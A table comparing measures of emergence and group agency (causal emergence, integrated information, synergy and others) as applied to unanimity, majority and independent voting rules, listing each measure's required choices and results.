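|---|---|---|---|---|
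| Original causal emergence | EI, in bits | Boundary, microstates, equal weights, permitted groupings | The group for unanimity; individual votes for majority and independent | Grain |
| Aaronson's matched comparison | Information under the same interventions at both scales | Boundary, microstates, a shared distribution or channel capacity | The group never has more than the individual votes | Grain, with no advantage for higher scales |
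| Revised causal emergence | CP, from 0 to 1 | Boundary, microstates, weights, order of comparison | The group gains for unanimity and majority; its grouping is invalid for independent | Grain, at one or more scales |
| Macro descriptions as useful models | Whether a macro model predicts correctly | Boundary, microstates, permitted interventions | Valid for unanimity and majority, not for independent | Grain |
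| Integrated information | Constraint lost at the weakest cut | Microstates, a version of the formula | 0 for all three | Grain and boundary |
| Synergy | Information that parts carry only together | Parts, target, time step, rule for redundancy | 0.130 bits for unanimity, 0.355 for majority, 0 for independent | Whether parts complement each other |
| Group agency as prediction | Whether a one-agent model stays correct after interventions | Boundary, variables, permitted interventions, kind of rationality | None is a non-trivial agent | Goals |
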